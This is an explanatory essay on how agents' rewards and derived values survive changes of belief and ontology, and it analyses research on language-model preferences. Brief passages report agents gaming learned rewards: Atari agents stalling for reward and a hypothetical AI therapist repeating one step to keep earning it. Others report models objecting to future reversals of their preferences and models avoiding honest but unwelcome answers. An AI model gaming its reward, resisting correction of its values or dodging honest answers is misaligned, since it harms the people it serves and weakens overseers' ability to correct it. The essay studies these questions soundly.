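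Some practical evidence comes from 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Both cases fit the theory, but the systems were small by today's standards, and the researchers could see what was wrong by watching the screen.

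Such a failure would be harder to notice in a system that appears to do useful work. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on human therapists' choices between transcripts. A patient who resists washing her hands for one minute has made progress, so the learned reward for this may be high. The AI could keep earning that reward by asking for one minute over and over, whereas a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop. A provider would probably notice and fix this problem, but might then have to do the same for the next intermediate goal.

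### Asking language models

Researchers measure the preferences of language models in much the same way. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The question was "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They asked it repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and fitted a score μ and a variance σ² to each outcome:

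$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape as σ(z) above. The variances allow choices about some outcomes to be noisier than choices about others.

The fit was better for more capable models, and the largest had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) for fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues call the scores utilities and describe them as a value system. But a question about the "implied" state of the world prompts the model to consider what else would be true, so the scores ought to behave like state values. For example, $5,000 would presumably score highly because of what it can buy.

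They tested for this with 20 small examples, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out and leaves the company. His probability of promotion is 0.7 if he works hard and 0.2 if he doesn't. For each model, the researchers looked for rewards at the two final states that would give all four states values close to the model's scores. The fit was closer for more capable models. The correlation between the error and a model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was −66%. The fit was poor when they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

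### How demanding the test is

Each example involves four scores, but their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so two scores can be fixed. That leaves two to predict per example, or 40 in all. For instance, if promotion is set to 1 and burnout to 0, then without discounting, working hard should score 0.7 and not working hard 0.2.

The order of the four states is easy to get right. A random order would fit some choice of rewards one time in twelve. A model could also do well by scoring each description on how pleasant or admirable it sounds, without taking into account which states lead to which. Working hard sounds better than not working hard, and both sound better than burning out. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 produced this way would fit Bob's case almost perfectly.

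The test also assumes that the starting states have no reward of their own. If a model valued hard work for its own sake, giving "works hard" a reward would fit its scores exactly, but a free reward for every state could fit any four numbers. The researchers therefore allow rewards only at the end. This makes the test meaningful, but a poor fit could mean either that the model doesn't connect work with promotion or that it cares about work directly.

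The meaning of the result with unrealistic probabilities depends on whether the models were told those probabilities. Suppose Bob's chance of promotion is changed to 20% if he works hard and 70% if he doesn't. If the researchers changed the numbers only in their own calculation, the poor fit shows that the models' scores match ordinary expectations about work better than strange ones. That is a useful check, but scores based on how nice things sound would pass it too. If the models were told the new probabilities, a poor fit means that the models failed to use them. A planner who accepted the new probabilities would have changed her ranking, as the traveller did when she heard about the bridge, and the fit would have stayed good.

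So the poor fit is evidence that the scores reflect how the world usually works, but not that a model computes them from its current beliefs, because cached values would give the same result. The revised text of *Utility Engineering* (2025) is a little more cautious than the first version, and says that causal links between outcomes underlie the models' utilities "in some cases".

In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues looked at uncertain events. Under Jeffrey's rule for desirability, a coherent chooser should score "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" at the average of her scores for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. More capable models came closer to this rule, with a correlation of −76.8% between error and MMLU result (−67.6% in the paper's revised version). For gambles with stated odds, such as a 50% chance of $100, the correlation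 was −90.9%.

The election test comes closer to measuring beliefs, because the model has to supply the probabilities itself. Suppose two Democratic candidates have scores of 0.2 and 0.6. A score of 0.5 for a Democratic win fits a 75% chance that the winner would be the second candidate, but any score between 0.2 and 0.6 would fit some probability. The test is therefore strict only if the researcher asks the model for its probabilities separately and checks whether it gives about 75%.

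### Reading scores as values

Mazeika and colleagues also infer what particular models care about, reporting, for instance, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This may be a bias in how the model values people. But the scores could also include assumptions about things the descriptions leave out, such as how old the people are or what saved them. The choices don't show which explanation is right, and this matters for anyone trying to correct the preference, because a false assumption would need information and a bad value would need training.

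The same ambiguity affects the finding that more capable models object more to future reversals of their own preferences. A model told only that a preference has reversed has to guess whether the cause was new evidence, like the news about the bridge, or a change of goals, like the traveller's pill.

### Later tests of the scores

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four kinds of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the basic finding that models choose coherently replicates well.

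They then checked whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and was promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time.

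Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model in other settings. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the scores as goals. There is a possible way out, though, which again involves beliefs. Extra effort is worth

$$\big[P(\text{win} \mid \text{effort}) - P(\text{win} \mid \text{no effort})\big] \times \big[u(\text{outcome}) - u(\text{no outcome})\big]$$

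where a win counts only if the sponsor then pays. A model that takes the competition to be fictional should put the first bracket at zero, and would then make no extra effort however much it cared about the outcome.

One control experiment counts against this explanation. When the promised outcome was harmful, the entries got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no promise attached. So the models responded to what the sponsor would fund. But training against harmful requests might have this effect even if the models don't consider consequences, so the question stays open. It would help to ask each model how likely it thought the payment was.

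In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models do the tasks they chose, so the consequences were real rather than fictional. They tested 20 models and again found that more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. When choosing between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than if it was creative. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

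These results are more convincing evidence of preferences, since the choice affected what the model did next. They still don't separate ends from means. A model might avoid stating an unwelcome truth because it disfavors giving such answers regardless of the user's reaction, or because it predicts that the user will be unhappy. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, which covers both cases.

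Other researchers have studied how stable the scores are. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes in much the same way in seven languages and in the middle of long programming tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) is, according to its subtitle, about how deployment context "reshapes" preferences and values. A model can rank outcomes differently in a new context without having changed its goals, because the context can also change what the model expects to follow from each outcome.

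*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a finer test than checking for circular preferences. The test uses seven versions of an outcome that range from weakest to strongest in one relevant property. A coherent chooser should rank them in order of that property. A model that scores outcomes by their general theme could rank very different outcomes consistently and still fail this test.

### Changing the beliefs and asking again

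The most direct way to find out whether a model values something as a means is to change what it believes the thing leads to. In Bob's case, let p be the model's probability that he gets promoted if he works hard, and q its probability if he doesn't. Let g be how much better promotion scores than burnout, and b how much the model likes hard work for its own sake. Then

$$u(\text{works hard}) - u(\text{does not}) = b + (p - q)\,g$$

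With the original probabilities, this gap is b + 0.5g. If a researcher then tells the model that Bob's company chooses whom to promote by lottery and that hard work makes no difference to burnout, p = q and the gap should shrink to b. If it shrinks to zero while the scores for promotion and burnout stay the same, the model valued hard work only as a means. Testing several values of p would be better than testing two, because the researcher could then check whether the gap changes in a straight line with slope g, as it should.

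The scores for the final states need checking each time, because the new information might change them too. For example, a promotion Bob won in a lottery may be worth less than one he earned.

If the gap doesn't shrink, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may not believe the story about the lottery, which we can check by asking it for Bob's chances. It may value hard work for its own sake. Or it may be repeating a judgement it learned in training without working out what follows in this case, like the traveller with cached values who kept going to the damaged bridge. Asking the model to think through the consequences before it chooses could help tell the last two apart, since this should change a cached judgement but not a basic preference.

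## When the states themselves are redrawn

Telling a language model that Bob's company promotes people by lottery changes the probabilities of states it can already describe. Other discoveries change the set of states itself. The traveller might learn that she has been using "the bridge" for two different things, or that the place she wants to reach does not exist. How much of her reward function still applies depends on how the discovery changes the states it is defined over.

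If only the probabilities change, all of it survives. After news of the flood, for example, she recomputes her values from the same rewards.

Now suppose she believes Model 1 and learns that bridges can be sound or rusted. A sound bridge leads to the goal with probability 0.95 and a rusted one with probability 0.2. She thinks this bridge is sound with probability 0.8, so her overall chance of crossing is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. But her model now has two states where it used to have one. To give them rewards, she can use a map φ from each new state to the old state it came from:

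$$r_{\text{new}}(s) = r_{\text{old}}(\varphi(s))$$

| New state | Old state | Reward carried over | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound bridge | Bridge | 0 | 0.72 | 0.855 |
| Rusted bridge | Bridge | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Ferry | Ferry | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Dead end | Dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map works for rewards but not for values. If she had stored only state values, she would value both kinds of bridge at 0.72 and choose a rusted bridge over the ferry.

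Carrying the old reward over is a sensible default, but other rewards fit her past choices equally well. For example, rewards of 0.1 for a sound bridge and −0.4 for a rusted one average to 0 under her beliefs, so they would have led to the same choices before she could tell the two apart. If Aronowitz is right that people's values lie partly in how they divide up their options, starting to sort bridges by rust may itself be a small change of values.

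In the hardest case, the new model lacks something that the reward function refers to. Suppose the traveller wants to cross because she believes the ghosts of her ancestors live on the far bank. Being among them has a reward of 1, and her model has never included a far bank without them. She then comes to believe that there are no ghosts. Her new model contains an empty far bank, but her reward function doesn't assign a reward for reaching it. Without that reward, she can't use the Bellman equation to calculate a value for the bridge, even if she knows exactly how likely it is to get her across.

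This is different from learning that the goal is out of reach. If she still believed in the ghosts but thought both crossings were certain to fail, the Bellman equation would give each crossing a value of 0, so her values would still be well defined.

### Why derived preferences survive better

Many nineteenth-century doctors wanted to eliminate foul air because they thought it caused cholera. Germ theory dropped this explanation but kept the concepts of cholera and health. A doctor who wanted clean air only for health could therefore start wanting clean water instead. She could work out new instrumental goals from the same terminal goal and the new transition model, without having to find a counterpart for foul air in germ theory.

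A doctor who had stored only a low value for foul air could not do this. She might look for whatever in the new theory most resembled foul air, and spend her budget on perfume. A short note of her reasons ("foul air, because of cholera") would prevent this. But people's notes are often incomplete. Someone may remember being taught to air a sickroom but not why.

Conflating state values with rewards therefore makes an agent more vulnerable to changes of ontology, because each value it treats as a reward is attached to a state that a new model might not contain. If de Font-Reaulx is right that people derive most of their values from a few basic ones, they could derive most of them again after such a change.

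A record of an agent's reasons for wanting something helps only if its new model still contains the end it was pursuing. The traveller may remember that she wanted the bridge for the sake of the ghosts, but if her new model has no ghosts, she can't use that memory to decide what to want now.

### Translating a utility function

An AI system that learns its own model of the world could also run into this problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified in terms of moving atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all.

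Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. But they usually care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may try to manipulate them. De Blanc instead proposes a way to translate the utility function.

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of what the agent observes in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. The aim is to find a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

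$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s_0} \varphi(s_0 \mid s)\, U_0(s_0)$$

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. One takes a new state, translates it into old states, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back. This should come close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also lead the agent to expect similar observations. The best maps make the following total as small as possible:

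$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \varphi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all states.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A program started from random maps between the old and new cells and improved them in small steps. Different runs settled on different maps, but the best of ten was sensible. It matched each end to the same end, each cell next to an end to its old counterpart, and the new middle cell to each of the two old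 inner cells with a probability of about one half. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

If the agent had wanted the cell next to the right-hand end, the same map would give that cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of 0.496. The middle cell is about half as good because of the shape of the corridor, not because anyone decided it should be.

Here too, one should translate rewards and recompute values. Suppose each step at the right-hand end earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The left-hand end then has a value of 7.29 in the old corridor. Translating that value would leave it at 7.29, but the true value in the longer corridor is 6.56.

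de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and that both models use time steps of the same length.

The town example shows another weakness of the method. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states. Suppose the goal and the dead end are landing places that look identical in fog, and the traveller switches from Model 1 to Model 2. Model 2 reverses the bridge's odds and leaves the ferry's even, so the two models match perfectly if φ swaps the goal and the dead end. The translated utility function would then make her want to reach the dead end, so she would set off over the damaged bridge.

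If the two places looked different, her observations would rule out the swap. Otherwise, we can't tell from structure alone whether she has learned something about the bridge or the names of the two places have been swapped. Anyone using the method first has to know which states are the same, at least for the states that matter most.

### The pointers problem

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of *latent variables* in people's models of the world. People infer these variables, such as a friend's happiness, rather than observing them directly. Someone who wants her friend to be happy would not be satisfied if the friend only looked happy. But her idea of happiness belongs to her model, and another mind might describe the same world without it. The *pointers problem* is to say what such variables correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another agent's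 model. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that people cared about friends and cool-looking trees long before anyone knew that these consist of quantum fields.

Abram Demski's essay *The Pointers Problem*, which discusses a post by Wentworth with the same title, uses depression as an example. People often speak of depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI understands all these links but has no variable for depression, and the people who want its help can't follow its model. The AI should not try to convince them that their depression is gone. It also should not adopt their cruder model, which would make it worse at helping them.

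A latent variable can make a model shorter or quicker to use without corresponding to anything that exists separately. But once people have such a variable, they may start to care about it as if it were a separate thing.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove under what condition latent variables in one model are guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variables must satisfy *mediation*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the variables are known. Alice can be sure that Bob's variables determine hers, whatever his are, exactly when hers also satisfy *redundancy*, meaning that one can work them out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

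Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. So if every latent variable Bob could choose must determine Alice's, then X₁ must determine Alice's latent variable, and by the same reasoning so must X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can work out the temperature from any large enough part of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one part give no information about a distant part. This suggests that de Blanc's agent could keep its goal when it adopts quantum physics, provided that the goal refers to temperature directly and the two theories make nearly the same predictions about the gas. (The theorem allows for small errors.)

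The condition of the traveller's bridge is another example. If a hundred people try to cross in the morning and a hundred in the afternoon, you can almost certainly tell from either group's results whether the bridge is sound or rusted. Given its condition, the two groups' results are independent. An engineer who describes the bridge in terms of stresses and bolts, but makes the same predictions, must therefore have variables that determine, at least approximately, whether it is sound.

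Some sets of observations have no latent variable of this kind. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees will probably need more complicated structures built from several such variables.

A guaranteed counterpart may also not be what the person cares about. Suppose a woman believes that her ancestors' ghosts make noises in her attic and cellar when they are restless. She can tell from the noises in either place whether the ghosts are restless, and nothing else connects the two sets of noises. A sceptic makes the same predictions but explains the noises by the wind. By the theorem, his variable determines hers, and his model has a strong wind wherever hers has restless ghosts. But she wants her ancestors to be at peace, and sheltering the house from the wind would not give her that.

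### Learning that there are no ghosts

Demski uses a series of cases about ghosts to locate the difficulty. If someone only wants ghosts to be happy and there are none, there is nothing to do. Learning that ghosts don't exist matters much more if she and almost everyone she knows justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. Even then, a helper could help her if she already had beliefs about how she would live without ghosts, because it could learn them from her. In the hardest version, she doesn't know what she would do. She would eventually settle on something, but she doesn't now trust that it would be good.

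Demski describes three possible reactions:

- She could give up the explanations but keep the values, and go on thinking that it is wrong to lie.
- She could give up every value that she explained by ghosts. She would still enjoy physical pleasure, beauty and dancing that isn't part of a ceremony.
- She could keep some of these values and drop others, perhaps by asking which she would have come to hold anyway and which came from a distorting belief in ghosts.

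The choice depends partly on whether honesty was ever a terminal goal. If she valued it only for the sake of the ghosts, it loses its value without them, but she should keep it if it also had a reward of its own. She may also find that honesty serves other ends, such as being able to trust her neighbours, and derive its value again from those. The selective reaction therefore seems the most reasonable, although it requires her to know much about her own reasons.

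But after sorting her values in this way, she still does not know what to do about her concern for the ghosts' happiness itself. She might transfer it to living relatives or to the memory of the dead, or drop it altogether. Demski thinks she would need philosophical help.

Wentworth suggests that a helper should find the most faithful translation between the two models and serve the translated values. Demski objects that even the best translation may be bad, and that the helper should then fail gracefully instead of acting on it. He proposes that an AI use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. These can include models that people don't yet understand. For example, people might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression to judge how depressed they are better than they can themselves. The standard works less well for the believer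 in ghosts, because she doesn't yet know what would count as a good model of what she cares about.

### Keeping the old states

Kosoy proposed, in the discussion of Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, that an agent never needs to give up the states its utility function is defined on. On this view, the traveller could keep her five original states permanently and put anything she learned about rust or river currents into a finer model of how those states lead to one another. Each state of the finer model would belong to one of the original five, so her rewards would always carry over, as they did when the bridge split in two.

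To care about people in this way, an agent needs a model of what a person is, with many details left open. Anything that fits the model counts as a person, whatever people turn out to be made of.

Demski replies that people switch between ways of describing the world. Someone might think sometimes like an economist, for whom individuals value only their own pleasure, and sometimes like a hippie, for whom people and things have good or bad energy. This person can't combine the two sets of values by assigning a probability to each description, because the values are largely about different things. Demski thinks reconciling them takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy answers that this is a question about humans, whose preferences are only partly coherent, and not about ideal agents. She would treat human preferences as changing over time and have an AI learn how they change,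 because she doesn't expect mathematical principles of rationality to settle it.

Demski also worried that an agent with coarse states would be so uncertain about the fine details that it would fear any unusual experiment might destroy the world. Kosoy says the agent would not be that uncertain, because its prior would consist of more specific hypotheses about those details.

Her proposal seems right for many ordinary changes, including most of what people learn from science. But it depends on choosing good states at the start. If a believer's states include "happy ghosts", "unhappy ghosts" and "no ghosts", she can learn that there are none the same way she learns about a damaged bridge. If they include only the first two, every hypothesis she can consider has ghosts in it, and she avoids the crisis only because no evidence could show her the mistake. Designers may be able to give an artificial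 agent states broad enough to prevent this, but people can't choose theirs in advance.

In a later review of Demski's essay, Kosoy agrees that the problem of ontology is real but doubts that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory solves it. One would still have to specify the language of the theory's propositions and how observations change their desirability.

### Is this only an extreme case of changing one's mind?

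The best argument that redrawing the states is a form of refinement comes from work on *awareness growth*, or coming to consider possibilities one had never thought of. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) imagines someone who has never heard of short stories and wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. De Canson argues that her beliefs already include the possibility "something else". When she hears about short stories, this splits into "short stories" and "something else still". On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, and the ordinary rules of probability apply to it.

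Critics object that nobody could sensibly assign a probability to such a catch-all. De Canson replies that familiar possibilities can be just as hard to assign probabilities to, and that the catch-all is sometimes easier. For example, if the friend who gave her the book talks mostly about experimental literature, she may find it easier to judge whether the book is neither a novel nor poetry than whether it is a novel.

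In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp "all other ways the world might be" well enough to have beliefs about them. They distinguish refinement from *expansion*, which adds possibilities inconsistent with all the old ones. A tenant who has considered only whether her rent will go up might realise that the owner could sell the flat.

Karni and Vierø (2012), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for updating beliefs in such cases that preserves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. *Awareness revision and belief extension* responds to counterexamples to this rule by dividing the update into two stages. The agent first settles which possibilities are the same in the old and new states of awareness, and only then extends its probabilities. The first stage resembles the matching of states that de Blanc's method needs.

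Suppose the traveller believes Model 1 and realises that the bridge might leave her stranded on an island. If she gives this a probability of 0.1 and keeps the ratio between the other two outcomes, her chance of reaching the goal becomes 0.72 and her chance of reaching the dead end 0.18. If being stranded has a reward of x and ends the episode, the bridge is worth

$$V(\text{bridge}) = 0.9\,(0.72 + 0.1x)$$

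She prefers it to the ferry as long as x is above −2.2, so she may not need to know x exactly. But she can't work out x from a catch-all or from the rule about ratios. She might have guessed an average reward for "somewhere else" from past surprises, but an average doesn't determine the reward of one particular place.

Karni and Vierø assume that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs never change. If the traveller's rewards depend only on things like food, warmth and company, she can work out x from how much of each the island offers. In general, a reward function carries over whenever the new model determines everything that the function depends on. In such cases, even a dramatic change of ontology is a kind of belief update. The ghosts are not such a case. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given, and don't explicitly consider cases in which she deletes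 possibilities.

De Blanc suggests that designers might also give an agent a utility function for every ontology before turning it on. Adopting a new ontology would then change only the probabilities of models for which the agent already had utilities. The designers would specify utilities in one ontology and have a program translate them into all the others. But the program would still need to handle the difficult cases, such as a model without ghosts.

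The traveller's belief in ghosts can also fade gradually. Let p be her probability that there are ghosts on the far bank, and y the missing reward for reaching an empty one. With Model 1's odds of crossing, the bridge is worth

$$V(\text{bridge}) = 0.72\,\big[p + (1-p)\,y\big]$$

Suppose she is already at the bridge and could turn back, which is worth 0.3 to her. At p = 0.99 she should cross unless y is below about −57, so she can safely ignore y. At p = 0.5 she should cross only if y is above −0.17, and at p = 0.1 only if it is above 0.35. As p falls smoothly, her decision depends more and more on y, which her reward function does not contain.

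If y is a fact about her that she would discover by visiting the empty bank, she can estimate it like any other unknown. The believers in Demski's hardest case can't do this, because they expect to have some reaction to a world without ghosts but don't trust that reaction to show what they should value.
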